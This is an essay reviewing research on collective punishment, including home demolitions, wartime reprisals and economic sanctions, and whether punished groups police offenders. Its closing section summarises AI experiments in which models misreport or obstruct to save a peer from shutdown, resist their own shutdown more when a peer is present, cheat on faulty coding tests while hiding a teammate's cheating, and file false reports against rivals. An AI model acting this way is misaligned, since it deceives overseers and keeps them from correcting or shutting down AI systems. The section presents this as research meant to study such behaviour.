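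Freedman and Klor also connected the change in opinion to later violence. Where precautionary demolitions had made opinion more radical, attacks by people from the district killed 6–10% more Israelis over the next 120 days. For this calculation, they assumed that demolitions affected attacks only by changing opinion. They acknowledge that demolitions might also have changed what armed groups could do, so the link is suggestive.

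Hatz (2020), in *Selective or collective?*, surveyed Palestinians about their exposure to demolitions, their views of the policy, including whether they saw it as selective, and their attitudes to the conflict. Demolition increased opposition to compromise when people interpreted it as indiscriminate. The army's own classification of a penalty as selective or collective may therefore be a poor guide to how it will affect people.

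Palestinians had reason to doubt that punitive demolitions were selective. According to the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, about half of the homes the army had demolished as punishment by 2004 were next to a suspect's home. These 295 neighbouring homes had housed 1,286 people. The army's public statements mentioned only the suspect's house. Benmelech and colleagues took their data from B'Tselem, so the punitive demolitions they call selective may include many neighbours' homes.

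### Whether families could prevent an attack

The best evidence that relatives policed attackers comes from Israeli officials. Benmelech and colleagues report that officials said some relatives of recruited bombers contacted the army and helped it try to stop the attack, hoping to save their houses. But the officials were defending the demolition policy and gave no count of such cases. Parents also have a much stronger reason than saving a house to stop a suicide bombing, because it will kill their child. Some of these families might have called the army without any threat of demolition.

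Many families never had the chance to intervene, because a bomber could easily hide his plans from them. Parents who found out and turned in their son might still lose their home, because the army also demolished the homes of people involved in attacks it had thwarted. B'Tselem reports that the policy covered any violent act against Israelis, even a failed one. A clear promise to spare families who reported a plan would have given them a better reason to come forward.

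Neighbours had even less influence. They might not have known the attacker's plans or that their own homes were at risk. Families near the Egyptian border could do nothing to save their homes, because the army wanted the land.

### German reprisals in the Second World War

German forces carried out far larger reprisals, punishing whole communities for resistance. In Serbia in autumn 1941, commanders ordered troops to shoot 100 people for every German killed. At Kragujevac in October, troops shot about 2,800 men and boys after an ambush outside the town. The local German commander had objected that nobody had shot a German soldier in Kragujevac itself. The townspeople could not have stopped the ambush, and keeping their own town quiet had not protected them.

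The massacres nevertheless affected the resistance. The royalist Chetniks reduced their attacks on the Germans, partly because they feared reprisals against civilians and partly because they wanted to save their strength and defeat the communist Partisans, whom they began fighting in November. The Partisans continued to attack the Germans and gained recruits among people fleeing the reprisals.

A reprisal also preceded the betrayal of Reinhard Heydrich's assassins. After Czechoslovak parachutists killed Heydrich, the senior German official in Prague, German police destroyed the village of Lidice on 10 June 1942 and shot its men. The villagers had played no part in the assassination. Six days later, the parachutist Karel Čurda informed on his comrades to the Gestapo. He feared for his family, but the Germans had also offered a large reward and an amnesty, so the reprisals may not have been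 decisive. His information led the Germans to the assassins, who died on 18 June. Less than a week later, the Germans destroyed a second village, Ležáky, whose people had helped the resistance.

A statistical study of occupied Belarus found that German troops burned fewer houses and killed fewer civilians where Soviet partisans attacked railways instead of German soldiers (Zhukov 2017). Villagers could therefore have reduced their danger without ending the resistance by persuading partisans to choose different targets. But many partisans took orders and supplies from Moscow, which made them, like the Viet Cong, hard for villagers to influence.

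In Italy, the danger to civilians depended heavily on how close the front line was. Bertazzini and Giorcelli compared municipalities that came within 40 kilometres of an active front with those that did not. Collective killings became ten times as likely when the front arrived, but killings of selected individuals did not become more likely. The increase was concentrated far from divisional headquarters, where officers could supervise soldiers less closely. Areas with more partisan resistance had relatively few collective killings. An Italian village would therefore have gained little protection by restraining its partisans, whatever German commanders threatened.

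Both studies concern where the Germans retaliated, not whether villagers then denounced or expelled partisans. German police files could supply some of the denunciations.

### Relatives of Chechen fighters

Human Rights Watch reported in 2009 that security forces in Chechnya were burning the homes of suspected rebels' relatives. High-ranking officials had warned on television that families would suffer unless they persuaded their sons to surrender. Unlike the family of a dead bomber, parents who could reach a son in the mountains might avoid punishment by persuading him to give himself up. But some fighters had broken off contact, and their parents could not bring them back.

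Pro-Russian forces also seized relatives as hostages. In early 2004, they detained dozens of relatives of Magomed Khambiev, the rebels' defence minister, and he surrendered in March. In December, armed men abducted eight relatives of the rebel president, Aslan Maskhadov. He did not surrender, and Russian forces killed him three months later. Khambiev's surrender shows that a threat to relatives can stop an experienced fighter, but he may have surrendered simply to get them released, without any pressure from his family to stop fighting.

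Threats were probably more effective when they came from people who knew the families. *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (Lyall, 2010) compared searches of Chechen villages by Russian units and pro-Russian Chechen units. Rebel attacks fell by about 40% after searches by the Chechen units, relative to similar searches by the Russian units. Lyall suggests that Chechen soldiers could identify rebels through their own contacts and make believable threats against people who refused to cooperate. Some had also been rebels and knew how the rebels operated, which could explain part of the difference. The study did not measure how often relatives informed on fighters or talked them into surrendering.

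The Chechen authorities did not always give families a way to avoid punishment. After rebels attacked Grozny in December 2014, Chechnya's leader, Ramzan Kadyrov, announced that if a fighter killed someone, he would expel the fighter's family and raze their home. Security forces and masked men destroyed several houses within days. The attackers were already dead, so their parents could no longer save the houses by turning them in.

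## Economic sanctions and support for the targeted government

Economic sanctions are usually a response to something a government has done, but most of the people they harm are its citizens. *The Human Consequences of Economic Sanctions* reviews 32 statistical studies, 30 of which found that sanctions made life worse in the target country, for instance by lowering incomes or raising mortality. States that impose broad sanctions hope that citizens will blame their own leaders for the hardship and press them to give in.

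Pressure or attack from abroad may instead lead citizens to blame the foreigners and support their own government more, which is called the rally-round-the-flag effect. The sociologist Johan Galtung described it in a 1967 study of sanctions on Rhodesia, whose white minority government had declared independence from Britain two years earlier. According to Seitz and Zazzaro's *Sanctions and Public Opinion* (2019), he argued that the sanctions failed to move the government because they encouraged nationalism. Galtung thought that hardship might unite a society at first and divide it only later, "perhaps much later, or even never". If he was right, a survey taken a year or two after sanctions begin could find a rally that does not last.

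### What citizens can do about a government

Because the offender is a government that commands the police and the army, in-group policing means protesting, voting against it, or, for ministers, generals and rich businesspeople, putting pressure on it from inside. Citizens who resent their leaders may do none of these things because they are afraid or see no point. The parallel with AI is weak, because a misbehaving AI system seldom has authority over the other systems that people might restrict along with it, unless it coordinates them as a team.

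The studies of behaviour that Seitz and Zazzaro review have mixed results. Marinov found that sanctions made leaders 28% more likely to lose power. Allen found more protest in democracies under sanctions, but fewer riots in sanctioned autocracies than in other autocracies. Wood found that governments under sanctions became more repressive, especially autocratic ones, which could explain why sanctioned autocracies had fewer riots. Grauvogel and colleagues found that the threat of sanctions increased protest but that imposing them did not, perhaps because people who protest against a threat can still hope to prevent the harm.

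These studies compare countries, and states may impose sanctions on leaders who already look weak. The studies also do not show what citizens think of their government. A leader can survive because people rally to him, because they fear him, or because the generals stay loyal.

### Russians who heard about the sanctions

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine at the end of February 2014, and the United States announced its first sanctions on 6 March. Vladimir Putin's approval ratings rose sharply and stayed high for more than four years. The annexation and the sanctions came so close together that the ratings alone cannot show which one Russians were responding to, although many commentators credited the sanctions.

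The political scientist Timothy Frye tried to separate them with two nationally representative surveys, one of 2,000 Russians in November 2016 and one of 1,600 in January 2017. He reminded some respondents about the sanctions before asking everyone to rate the Russian leadership from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings from his paper, *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?* (Frye 2017).

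| What people heard before answering | November 2016 | January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.52 | 3.59 |
| The US has imposed sanctions | 3.40 | 3.71 |
| The EU has imposed sanctions | 3.46 | – |
| The US has imposed sanctions because of Crimea | – | 3.95 |

Reminders of the sanctions alone made no clear difference. Ratings were slightly lower with a reminder in November and slightly higher in January, but both differences could easily be due to chance. When the reminder mentioned Crimea, the average rating was 0.36 points higher on a five-point scale than with no reminder, and significantly higher than with a reminder of the sanctions alone. (Frye's summary mistakenly calls the 0.36-point difference 36 percentage points.) Frye concludes that Russians rallied in response to the annexation rather than the sanctions.

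The experiment does not rule out a modest rally. Frye's significance test for January implies a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way, so the reminder's true effect could have been as high as 0.3. None of the groups he describes heard about Crimea without also hearing about the sanctions, so respondents may have been expressing approval of the annexation, as Frye thinks, or support for a leader whom foreigners were punishing for an act the respondents approved of. Either way, the response depended on what Russians thought of the annexation. A December 2017 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2020) found that 79% opposed returning Crimea in exchange for an end to American sanctions. People who approve of what their government did have no reason to restrain it except to avoid the penalty.

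In November, mentioning the sanctions also lowered Russians' average rating of the United States from 2.10 to 1.92. *Crimea, Economic Sanctions and Rallying Around the Flag in Russia* (Frye 2019) reports that this happened only among Putin's supporters. In January, interviewers told some people that Donald Trump might weaken the sanctions, and those people rated the United States 0.31 points higher than people who were not told. Many Russians therefore resented the punisher without becoming more loyal to their own leaders, and their resentment seems to have depended on the sanctions continuing.

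Russians who already distrusted Putin, or who had been in economic difficulty in the past year, rated the leadership lower when they heard about the sanctions, as supporters of sanctions would hope. A reminder of the weak economy cut support sharply in most groups. But Putin may have escaped some of the blame. In another survey experiment, *When the party's over* (2019), Russians blamed the cabinet and parliament for economic hardship, while only the president gained from Crimea. Unhappy citizens are little threat to a leader who gets credit for the offence while others are blamed for the hardship that follows.

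### Districts that lost more trade

Gold, Hinz and Valsecchi (2023), in *Sanctions’ Impact on Elections*, reached the opposite conclusion from Frye about the same sanctions. They asked whether Putin and his party gained more votes in places the sanctions had hurt more.

They first estimated what each region would have exported without sanctions, using a standard model that predicts trade between two places from their size, the barriers between them and their other trading options. They kept the barriers at their level before the sanctions, let everything else adjust, and compared the predicted exports with actual exports in 2014 and 2015. A region that exported goods worth 97 when the model predicted 100 had lost 3% of its exports to the sanctions. They then compared the change in votes across about 2,200 districts, from the last elections before the sanctions (2011 and 2012) to the first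 ones after (2016 and 2018).

Where exports fell an extra 2.9% (one standard deviation), the vote share of Putin and his party rose an extra 1.4 percentage points (with a 95% margin of error of about 0.6). Their overall share rose 6.3 points in the same period. The gains came mainly from the Communists, who campaign more on restoring Russia's greatness than on Marxism. The liberal opposition neither gained nor lost.

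The figure of 1.4 points is safer than the much larger one in the paper's abstract, a 13% increase in the ruling side's vote share in the average district, meaning 13% of its existing share. If that share was about 56%, the average of the official national results in 2011 and 2012, the increase would be about seven points, which is more than the whole rise. Exposure to sanctions could have had so large an effect only if the average district were about five standard deviations away from having no losses. That is impossible if, as the paper also reports, about a fifth of the districts were in regions whose exports grew because of the sanctions.

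Two checks support the finding. The districts that later lost more trade had not been moving towards Putin in earlier elections. Gold and colleagues also looked for signs of fraud, such as too many polling stations reporting exactly 50% or 75%, and these signs did not increase more where the sanctions hit harder. Fraud that leaves no round numbers could still distort the results. Vote shares may have become a worse measure of support since then. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, the ruling party's success in the September 2026 parliamentary election required fraud on an unprecedented scale.

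Neither check deals with the annexation. The regions with the heaviest losses were mostly in western Russia, close to the countries that imposed the sanctions. People there also live closer to Ukraine, and the events of 2014 may have affected them more than they affected people in Siberia. If so, they would have become more supportive of Putin after 2014 and not before, as Gold and colleagues found, even if they did not care about lost trade.

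### Why reminders and trade losses can give different answers

Both results could be right, because the two methods measure different things. Suppose the sanctions had raised support for Putin by five points everywhere. Frye might have missed this, because everyone in his surveys had been living under sanctions for more than two years, and reminding people of the sanctions has little effect if they have already made up their minds. Gold and colleagues would have missed it too, because they compare districts, and support would have risen equally in all of them. Suppose instead that support had risen by eight points in districts that lost a lot of trade and by two points elsewhere. Gold and colleagues would detect the difference, but the reminder in Frye's surveys might still have no effect.

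Many Russians may also not have connected the sanctions with their own lives. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Few Russians Are Anxious About Western Sanctions* reports a poll by the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, in which 53% said sanctions had caused their household no problems and 18% said they had caused serious ones. A reminder draws attention to the sanctions even among people they have not hurt. Lost trade affects a district whether or not its people know the cause, and the effect of that loss on votes includes the effect of the government's response, such as helping local firms or blaming the West on television.

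The two studies do conflict over people who are suffering. Frye found that Russians in economic difficulty turned away from their leaders when they heard about the sanctions, while Gold and colleagues found that harder-hit districts turned towards them. This may be because some of Frye's respondents had troubles unrelated to the sanctions, or because struggling districts also contain people who are doing well. Frye chose at random who heard the reminder, so his comparison is more trustworthy, but a sentence from an interviewer is a very weak substitute for the experience of sanctions. Gold and colleagues studied real losses but could not separate their effect from that of the annexation. Together, the studies give little evidence that the sanctions themselves caused a large rally, though a small one in the hardest-hit places is possible.

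### Gas prices in Ukraine

Seitz and Zazzaro had data on individuals who suffered different losses. At the start of 2006, the Russian state company Gazprom cut off gas to Ukraine in a dispute over prices, and gas prices there more than doubled that month. Russia never called this a sanction, but it had used cheap gas to draw Ukraine away from the European Union. Households with central or gas heating could not easily change fuel or use less, while those that burned wood or coal had more choice.

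A survey asked the same 4,897 people in 2004 and 2007 which political and economic systems they preferred for Ukraine. Seitz and Zazzaro treated a move towards Western-style systems as rallying behind Ukraine's government, because it favoured those systems. Among people who did not prefer Western-style democracy in 2004, 21% of those with central gas preferred it by 2007, compared with 8.5% of those without it. The table shows the estimated effect of a central gas connection, in percentage points, after adjusting for differences such as age, region and town size.

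| Connection | Preference for Western-style democracy | Preference for a market economy |
|---|---|---|
| Central gas | +13.3 | +12.1 |
| Central heating | +7.6 | +8.9 |

Without the adjustment, the estimate for political views has the opposite sign, at −4.6 points. Seitz and Zazzaro explain that connected households were already more pro-Western, and people who hold the most pro-Western view cannot move further. That is a good reason to distrust the unadjusted figure, but the adjusted one has a similar weakness, because people's answers vary somewhat from one survey to the next. In a group with many pro-Western members, more of those who happened to give another answer in 2004 would return to a pro-Western one in 2007, even if gas prices had no effect.

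The Orange Revolution also took place between the two surveys and brought the pro-Western government to power, so townspeople with central heating may have become more pro-Western for that reason. Even if the gas dispute changed their views, the change is better evidence of hostility to Russia than of loyalty to the government. People whose heating depends on Gazprom have a practical reason to want closer ties with Europe, whatever they think of their president. Too few people said which party they would vote for to test whether they also rallied to the government.

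### When a small penalty provokes a large reaction

In 2015, the EU required goods from Israeli settlements in the West Bank to carry a label stating their origin. *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (Grossman, Manekin and Margalit, 2018) found that the decision increased Israelis' support for hardline policies and their hostility to Europe. According to Seitz and Zazzaro, both supporters and opponents of the government reacted this way. The label costs most Israelis nothing, so lost income cannot explain the backlash. Israelis may have seen the label as an insult, or as the first step towards a boycott.

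The punisher's stated reason can also make a difference. Sejersen tested this in Venezuela with a survey experiment, *Winning Hearts and Minds with Economic Sanctions?* (2020). Some people read that the United States had imposed sanctions to defend widely accepted norms such as human rights. Others read that it had imposed them because it considered Venezuela a threat, the reason given in a 2015 American order. According to *In defense of international sanctions*, by Blauberger, Makaradze and Spilker, people were more likely to consider the sanctions legitimate, and less likely to rally, when the stated reason was human rights.

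Blauberger and colleagues ran a related experiment in March 2023 with 2,000 people each in Hungary and Poland, whose governments the EU had accused of undermining the courts. Respondents judged packages of sanctions that differed in their design, their stated purpose and who supported them. People were more willing to accept sanctions that followed fair procedures, that the EU presented as protecting the rule of law, and that their own country's opposition supported. The opposition's support seemed to matter about as much as the design.

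Opposition politicians often avoid giving that support because they fear being called traitors. Blauberger and colleagues point out that this can make a rally self-fulfilling. If nobody at home defends the sanctions, citizens hear only the government's explanation. The same could happen in a village or a football club where nobody dares to blame the offender. Hungarians and Poles could still read independent newspapers and vote for an opposition, so the finding may not apply to a dictatorship.

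### Comprehensive and targeted sanctions compared

States turned to targeted sanctions partly to avoid rallying citizens around their government. If a sanction freezes a minister's foreign bank account but doesn't raise bread prices, citizens have less reason to feel attacked. Frye suggests this is why he found no rally in Russia. But his surveys covered only one set of sanctions, so he could not compare targeted sanctions with broader ones.

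Two studies compared the two kinds of sanction directly. Grossman and colleagues described different sanctions to Israelis and varied who imposed them. Blauberger and colleagues reported that the type of sanction made little difference to the backlash. Israelis were likely to support concessions only in the most extreme case, a comprehensive boycott by a country they regarded as a key ally. The boycotts were hypothetical, and a real one might have made them more stubborn or more frightened than they expected.

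Rezaeedaryakenari, Ghafouri and Kasap (2025), in *Who rallies round the flag?*, studied reactions to the sanctions that the first Trump administration imposed on Iran. They trained software to judge the attitude to the Iranian government in nearly two million tweets by more than 1,000 Iranian influencers. Comprehensive sanctions generally improved attitudes, even among moderate opponents of the government. Targeted sanctions led to a smaller improvement, and its size depended heavily on whom they targeted. In a related article published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *The Paradox of Economic Sanctions Against Non-Democratic Regimes*, the researchers suggest that nationalists who criticise the government may still see sanctions as an affront to the country's sovereignty.

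This is the best evidence that narrower sanctions provoke less solidarity, but it comes from people with large Twitter followings, who are unlike most Iranians. Many are politicians, journalists or activists, who gain or lose from what they say in public. Tweets about the government may also become friendlier because critics fall silent under pressure.

The distinction between targeted and comprehensive sanctions is also less clear than it sounds. The Russian sanctions that Frye calls narrowly targeted included restrictions on major banks, and Gold and colleagues found that these raised costs for Russian companies in general. In Venezuela, the United States first sanctioned individuals and later restricted finance, gold, oil and finally all dealings with the government. *Hurting Your Own Allies* (2025), a study based partly on about 50 interviews with Venezuelan businesspeople, argues that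 each measure was targeted in theory but that together they amounted to comprehensive sanctions.

### Whether sanctions split the elite

Ordinary citizens of an autocracy can do little to restrain their rulers, so many targeted sanctions aim at people who can. *Have Venezuela Sanctions Failed?* (Rodriguez, 2021) describes how this might work. An insider deserts the government if the sanction's personal cost to him, R, exceeds the benefit of staying loyal, B. Suppose a general's position brings him 100,000 dollars a year. He will stay if a sanction costs him 30,000, but he will leave if it costs him 150,000 and he can avoid it by changing sides.

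A few desertions may achieve nothing, because the government falls only if it loses too many of the people it needs to stay in power. Rodriguez thinks the sanctions on Venezuela were too weak to cause enough desertions, so most insiders accepted the penalty and stayed. The model is based on the assumption that insiders would escape the sanctions by deserting. If they doubt this, they have no reason to leave, however large R becomes. Many of the threats to villages and families had the same weakness.

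Events in Venezuela fit this account. In January 2019, the opposition leader Juan Guaidó declared himself interim president and the United States imposed sanctions on the state oil company, openly hoping that the army would change sides, but too few officers did. According to *Hurting Your Own Allies*, Nicolás Maduro strengthened his hold on power between 2017 and 2024 while his popularity declined. His survival therefore did not depend on a rise in public support.

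The sanctions did split Maduro's opponents. Private companies had been a main source of support for the opposition, and the sanctions cut off their credit, supplies and markets. Some failed or moved into the informal economy, while a new business elite with close ties to the government emerged. This may have increased B in Rodriguez's model, because good connections are worth more when legal trade is difficult. But the economy had been shrinking for more than three years before the first financial sanctions, so Maduro's policies had already done much of this damage.

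An offer to lift the sanctions achieved a little more. In October 2023, Maduro's government agreed to conditions for a free election the next year, and the United States suspended its sanctions on oil, gold and finance for six months. The government then kept the most popular opposition candidate off the ballot, and the United States restored the sanctions.

### How often sanctions change policy

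The best-known count, by Hufbauer and colleagues, classed 40 of 115 sanctions cases between 1914 and 1990 as successes. The political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of the 40. He argued that in most of the others, force had decided the outcome or the target had never conceded. Both counts mix broad and narrow sanctions.

In 2016 the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of researchers, judged that targeted sanctions imposed by the United Nations had made the target change its behaviour in about 10% of episodes. This figure is not directly comparable with Hufbauer's 35%, because the researchers used different cases and different standards of success. Several studies that Seitz and Zazzaro cite conclude that sanctions on authoritarian governments work better when they hit the elite instead of the whole population. But states may save comprehensive sanctions for the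 governments least likely to give in.

Neither count shows why a sanction succeeded. A government might concede because citizens protested or generals complained, which are forms of in-group policing, but it might also concede because it ran out of money.

### Rallies caused by war

Sanctions often come with a war or the threat of one, so people may be rallying against that rather than against the sanctions. The two are hard to separate in Iran. Farzanegan and Gholipour (2026) compared surveys from 2005, before the main international sanctions, and 2020, when sanctions were at their harshest. The share of Iranians who were very proud of their nationality rose from 63% to 84%, and the share with a great deal of confidence in the armed forces rose from 21% to 70%. Confidence in the civilian government and parliament hardly increased. If this was a rally, it was around the nation and the army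 rather than the politicians who might negotiate an end to the sanctions.

The comparison uses only two surveys, taken 15 years apart, so other events in between could explain the change. Islamic State attacked Tehran in 2017, and American forces killed Iran's best-known general, Qassem Soleimani, in January 2020. Either event could have increased confidence in the armed forces even without sanctions.

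The clearest recent evidence of a rally comes from Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Elinder, Erixson and Hammar (2026), in *The Effects of the Invasion of Ukraine on Russian Sentiments*, compared Russians who answered surveys shortly before the invasion with those who answered after it. Support for Putin, optimism about the future and hostility to the West all rose, and fewer people wanted to emigrate. The effect appeared in most groups but not among people in Moscow. Some Russians may have been afraid to answer honestly, but many were still willing to express disapproval, as shown by the fall in support when Putin called up reservists that September. Support recovered once the call-up ended.

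Western countries imposed severe sanctions within days of the invasion, so this comparison also includes the first reaction to them. CSIS's *Russian Attitudes Are Shifting as the War's Effects Come Home* lists the sanctions among the four main shocks to Russian opinion during most of the war. The call-up is still a useful contrast, because Russia's own leaders imposed that heavy burden on families, who turned against the government for a time. Sanctions also cause hardship, but the government can blame foreigners for it.

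Later polls suggest that wanting relief does not make people willing to undo the offence. More Russians have consistently favoured freezing the war along the current front line than fighting on to take the rest of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, but only about 18% support returning occupied land, according to CSIS.

A military attack can also produce public displays of unity, which are weak evidence about the effect of sanctions. According to the Journal of Democracy, there were daily pro-government rallies across Iran after the 2026 attack, and no credible reports of major defections from the army or the Revolutionary Guards. Iran had already been under harsh sanctions for years, so the attack is the more likely cause. The authorities also called people to gather and sent a loyal militia, the Basij, to watch neighbourhoods, so the crowds are a poor measure of what Iranians thought.

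The Stimson Center reports that after a ceasefire on 8 April and the start of talks with the United States, people also used the gatherings to denounce negotiation as betrayal, and hardline factions used them to compete for influence. Members of the punished group were by then putting pressure on their leaders, as the theory of sanctions predicts, but they were demanding that the leaders concede less.

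## How AI systems treat other AI systems in tests

AI models learn from human writing, so they might respond to other AI systems much as people respond to members of their own group. Researchers have recently begun to test this. Models protected other models from shutdown in some experiments and reported them for cheating in others.

### Models that protect a peer from shutdown

Peer-preservation means that an AI model acts, without being told to, to keep another AI model from being shut down or deleted. The main evidence comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study by Potter and colleagues (2026) at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses. They tested eight models: Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, and DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7 from Chinese companies. They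 gave each model a routine job in a fictional company, such as grading another model's work or managing files. If the model did the job faithfully, the company would shut down or delete the other model, which the researchers call its peer. The instructions did not mention protecting the peer, and the model only received information about how the two had worked together.

All eight models sometimes misreported or obstructed to protect a peer AI system. They did this even when they recognised the peer as uncooperative, but more often when it had been cooperative, with rates of up to 99%.

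*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash obstructed the shutdown of a friendly peer in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead tended to refuse openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal is less dangerous because people can still shut the peer down themselves, while a false report may keep them from learning that they have a reason to do so.

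As a control, the researchers compared how models reacted to their own shutdown with and without a peer. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro obstructed its own shutdown in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without one. In a separate experiment with four models, Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found that self-preservation rose from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash when the scenario included a peer. Yang also found full compliance in part of this small sample.

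*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication published on the forum LessWrong, covered five of the original models. In the records, the model's trust in its peer was rated 9.5 out of 10 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. In most scenarios, models again protected better peers more. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones. The results for Gemini 3 Flash, the source of the 99.7% figure, have been the hardest to reproduce. Some of its rates differed from the original ones by more than 20 points, and Potter's team also got different results when it reran the model with the same set-up.

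### Solidarity, reluctance to cause harm, or imitation

Potter and colleagues do not know why the models behave this way. They suggest that the models could be copying patterns in human writing, that they could have a general aversion to harming other agents, or that there could be "something resembling AI solidarity", according to Rogelberg's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026). Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute who was not involved in the study, called the idea of model solidarity "a bit too anthropomorphic", according to AI News' *AI models lie, cheat and steal to protect other models* (2026), a repost of a Wired article.

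In some trials of the replication, the researchers tested the solidarity explanation by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. If models were loyal to AI systems as a group, they should have protected the AI peer more than the human. The four models tested showed no significant difference. The experiment could have missed a small difference, but it gives no sign of special loyalty to AI.

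This result fits a general reluctance to cause harm, which models might have learned in safety training and applied too broadly. It equally fits imitation of people, who often cover for colleagues, especially ones they like. In the human experiments on personal closeness, participants also wanted the authorities to go easier on those close to them. Loyalty to a trusted partner differs from loyalty to a group, so a model that protects a partner might do nothing for an AI system it has never dealt with.

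The scenarios may also have encouraged the behaviour. A model that finds a record of a warm friendship just before it has to grade the friend might treat the record as a hint about how to act, or play a part in what looks like a story. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research which found that models tried to avoid shutdown largely because their prompts stressed the importance of achieving a goal. The attempts almost disappeared when that language was removed. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley study, said that her team's prompts contained nothing of the kind. This addresses the possible effect of goal-focused language, but the company and the friendship were still invented.

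Simple misunderstanding is a less likely explanation, at least for Kimi K2.5. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* found that in 99% of the runs in which the model misbehaved, its written reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and offered a justification. The replication also found that longer reasoning increased peer-preservation in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. The models may therefore not all protect peers for the same reason.

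### Whether models report a teammate that cheats

The best evidence of in-group policing by AI models comes from a randomised experiment with 420 teams. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put three copies of the same model in each team and gave each copy a coding task with one faulty test, so honest code could not pass every test. They scripted a fourth team member, which either admitted to cheating, said it had reported the faulty test, or posted nothing. The table shows the percentage of copies that cheated and, where the fourth member posted a message, the percentage that read it.

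| Model | Teammate silent | Teammate honest | Teammate cheated | Read the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 45 | 98 | 98 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78 | 73 | 90 | 85 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 73 | 77 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

When the teammate had admitted to cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user in 93% of its final reports and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 87%. The other five models did so in about 6% of theirs. That low rate doesn't show that they were protecting the teammate, because GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the teammate's message and so had nothing to report. Most copies of the other four models had also cheated, and reporting the teammate could have drawn attention to their own conduct.

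Some copies used the teammate's confession as an excuse. Among those that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal when the teammate had confessed, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. One DeepSeek agent told the user it was following "the team's established practice". Telling the agents that a human auditor read the team's chat made no clear difference to how often they reported the teammate.

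The Claude models complained to the user and rarely to the offending teammate. Only two agents, both Claude Opus, replied to the teammate in the chat, and both urged it to tell its own user. The agents had instructions not to discuss their tasks with each other, which may have discouraged others from replying.

Anthropic asks for this kind of reporting in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Claude should not collude with other AI systems, including copies of itself, in rogue behaviour, and should report such behaviour to the people it works for even if they haven't asked. The experiment cannot show whether this guidance caused the reports. Kahn notes that Anthropic does not tell Claude in the constitution to protect other models, but does promise to try to preserve the weights of retired ones, which might suggest to Claude that preventing deletion matters. Claude Haiku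 4.5, which refused to help shut down its peers, came out before Anthropic published this version.

### What happens when agents police each other

AI agents find it easier to notice an offender than to do something useful about it. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had four copies of GPT-5.4 mini cook soup together in a video game. In most games, they secretly instructed one copy to break its promises, take over other players' jobs or put ingredients in inconvenient places. Its teammates named it as a source of trouble in 88–97% of these games, depending on the type of misconduct. A teammate both named it and described the problem in a single message in only 31–61% of them, and also said what to do in that message in only 12–20%.

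The teammates could not reform the offender, only work around it, because the researchers had fixed its behaviour. Their instructions also told them to point out problems, so the experiment shows that they could detect an offender, but not that they would report one unasked. Policing also reduced output in teams with no offender, which produced 37.5% less when Heo and colleagues told agents to identify whoever was causing a breakdown.

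Agents can also misuse the power to report each other. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated competition between AI agents in marketing, chatbot services and fishing. Any agent could get another removed by reporting it for breaking the rules. The researchers made half of the agents "bad", either by training them on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice, or by prompting them to win at all costs. In marketing and chatbot services, the trained bad agents filed many false reports against competitors, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Miceli and Segerson's warning that a threatened group may hand over an innocent member could therefore also apply to AI systems.

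In the fishing simulation, the same trained agents filed mostly accurate reports. Overfishing by one agent depleted the lake for all of them, so each had a selfish reason to get the real offender removed. A collective penalty is supposed to create the same incentive, but no punisher imposed the loss in this simulation. The agents prompted to win at all costs also filed many false reports there too.

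False reports became less of a problem when the system tracked how reliable each agent had been and penalised repeated misbehaviour more heavily. The best version wrongly removed half as many good agents as the simple system did and caught the same share of bad ones.

### Group loyalty and conformity

Some earlier studies have found that AI agents favour members of their own group, even when the groups are arbitrary. Chen (2026) argues in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that the agents are mostly copying what they see. He divided agents into groups with names such as Blue and Gold and had them share points for ten rounds. When agents could not keep any points for themselves, the group's name alone typically led them to give insiders about six more points out of ten than outsiders. When they could keep points, the gap fell to about two.

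Agents favoured their own group much more after watching it favour its own members, and the gap widened by about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. When Chen invented a history in which the agent's group favoured the other side, all 15 models also favoured the other side. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity to outsiders but hardly copied favouritism towards its own group.

If AI agents copy what they see, a group's first responses to an offence could strongly influence whether it adopts a norm of compliance or of opposition. DeepSeek agents in the coding experiment cheated in 98% of cases after a teammate admitted to cheating and in 45% after a teammate described an honest solution.

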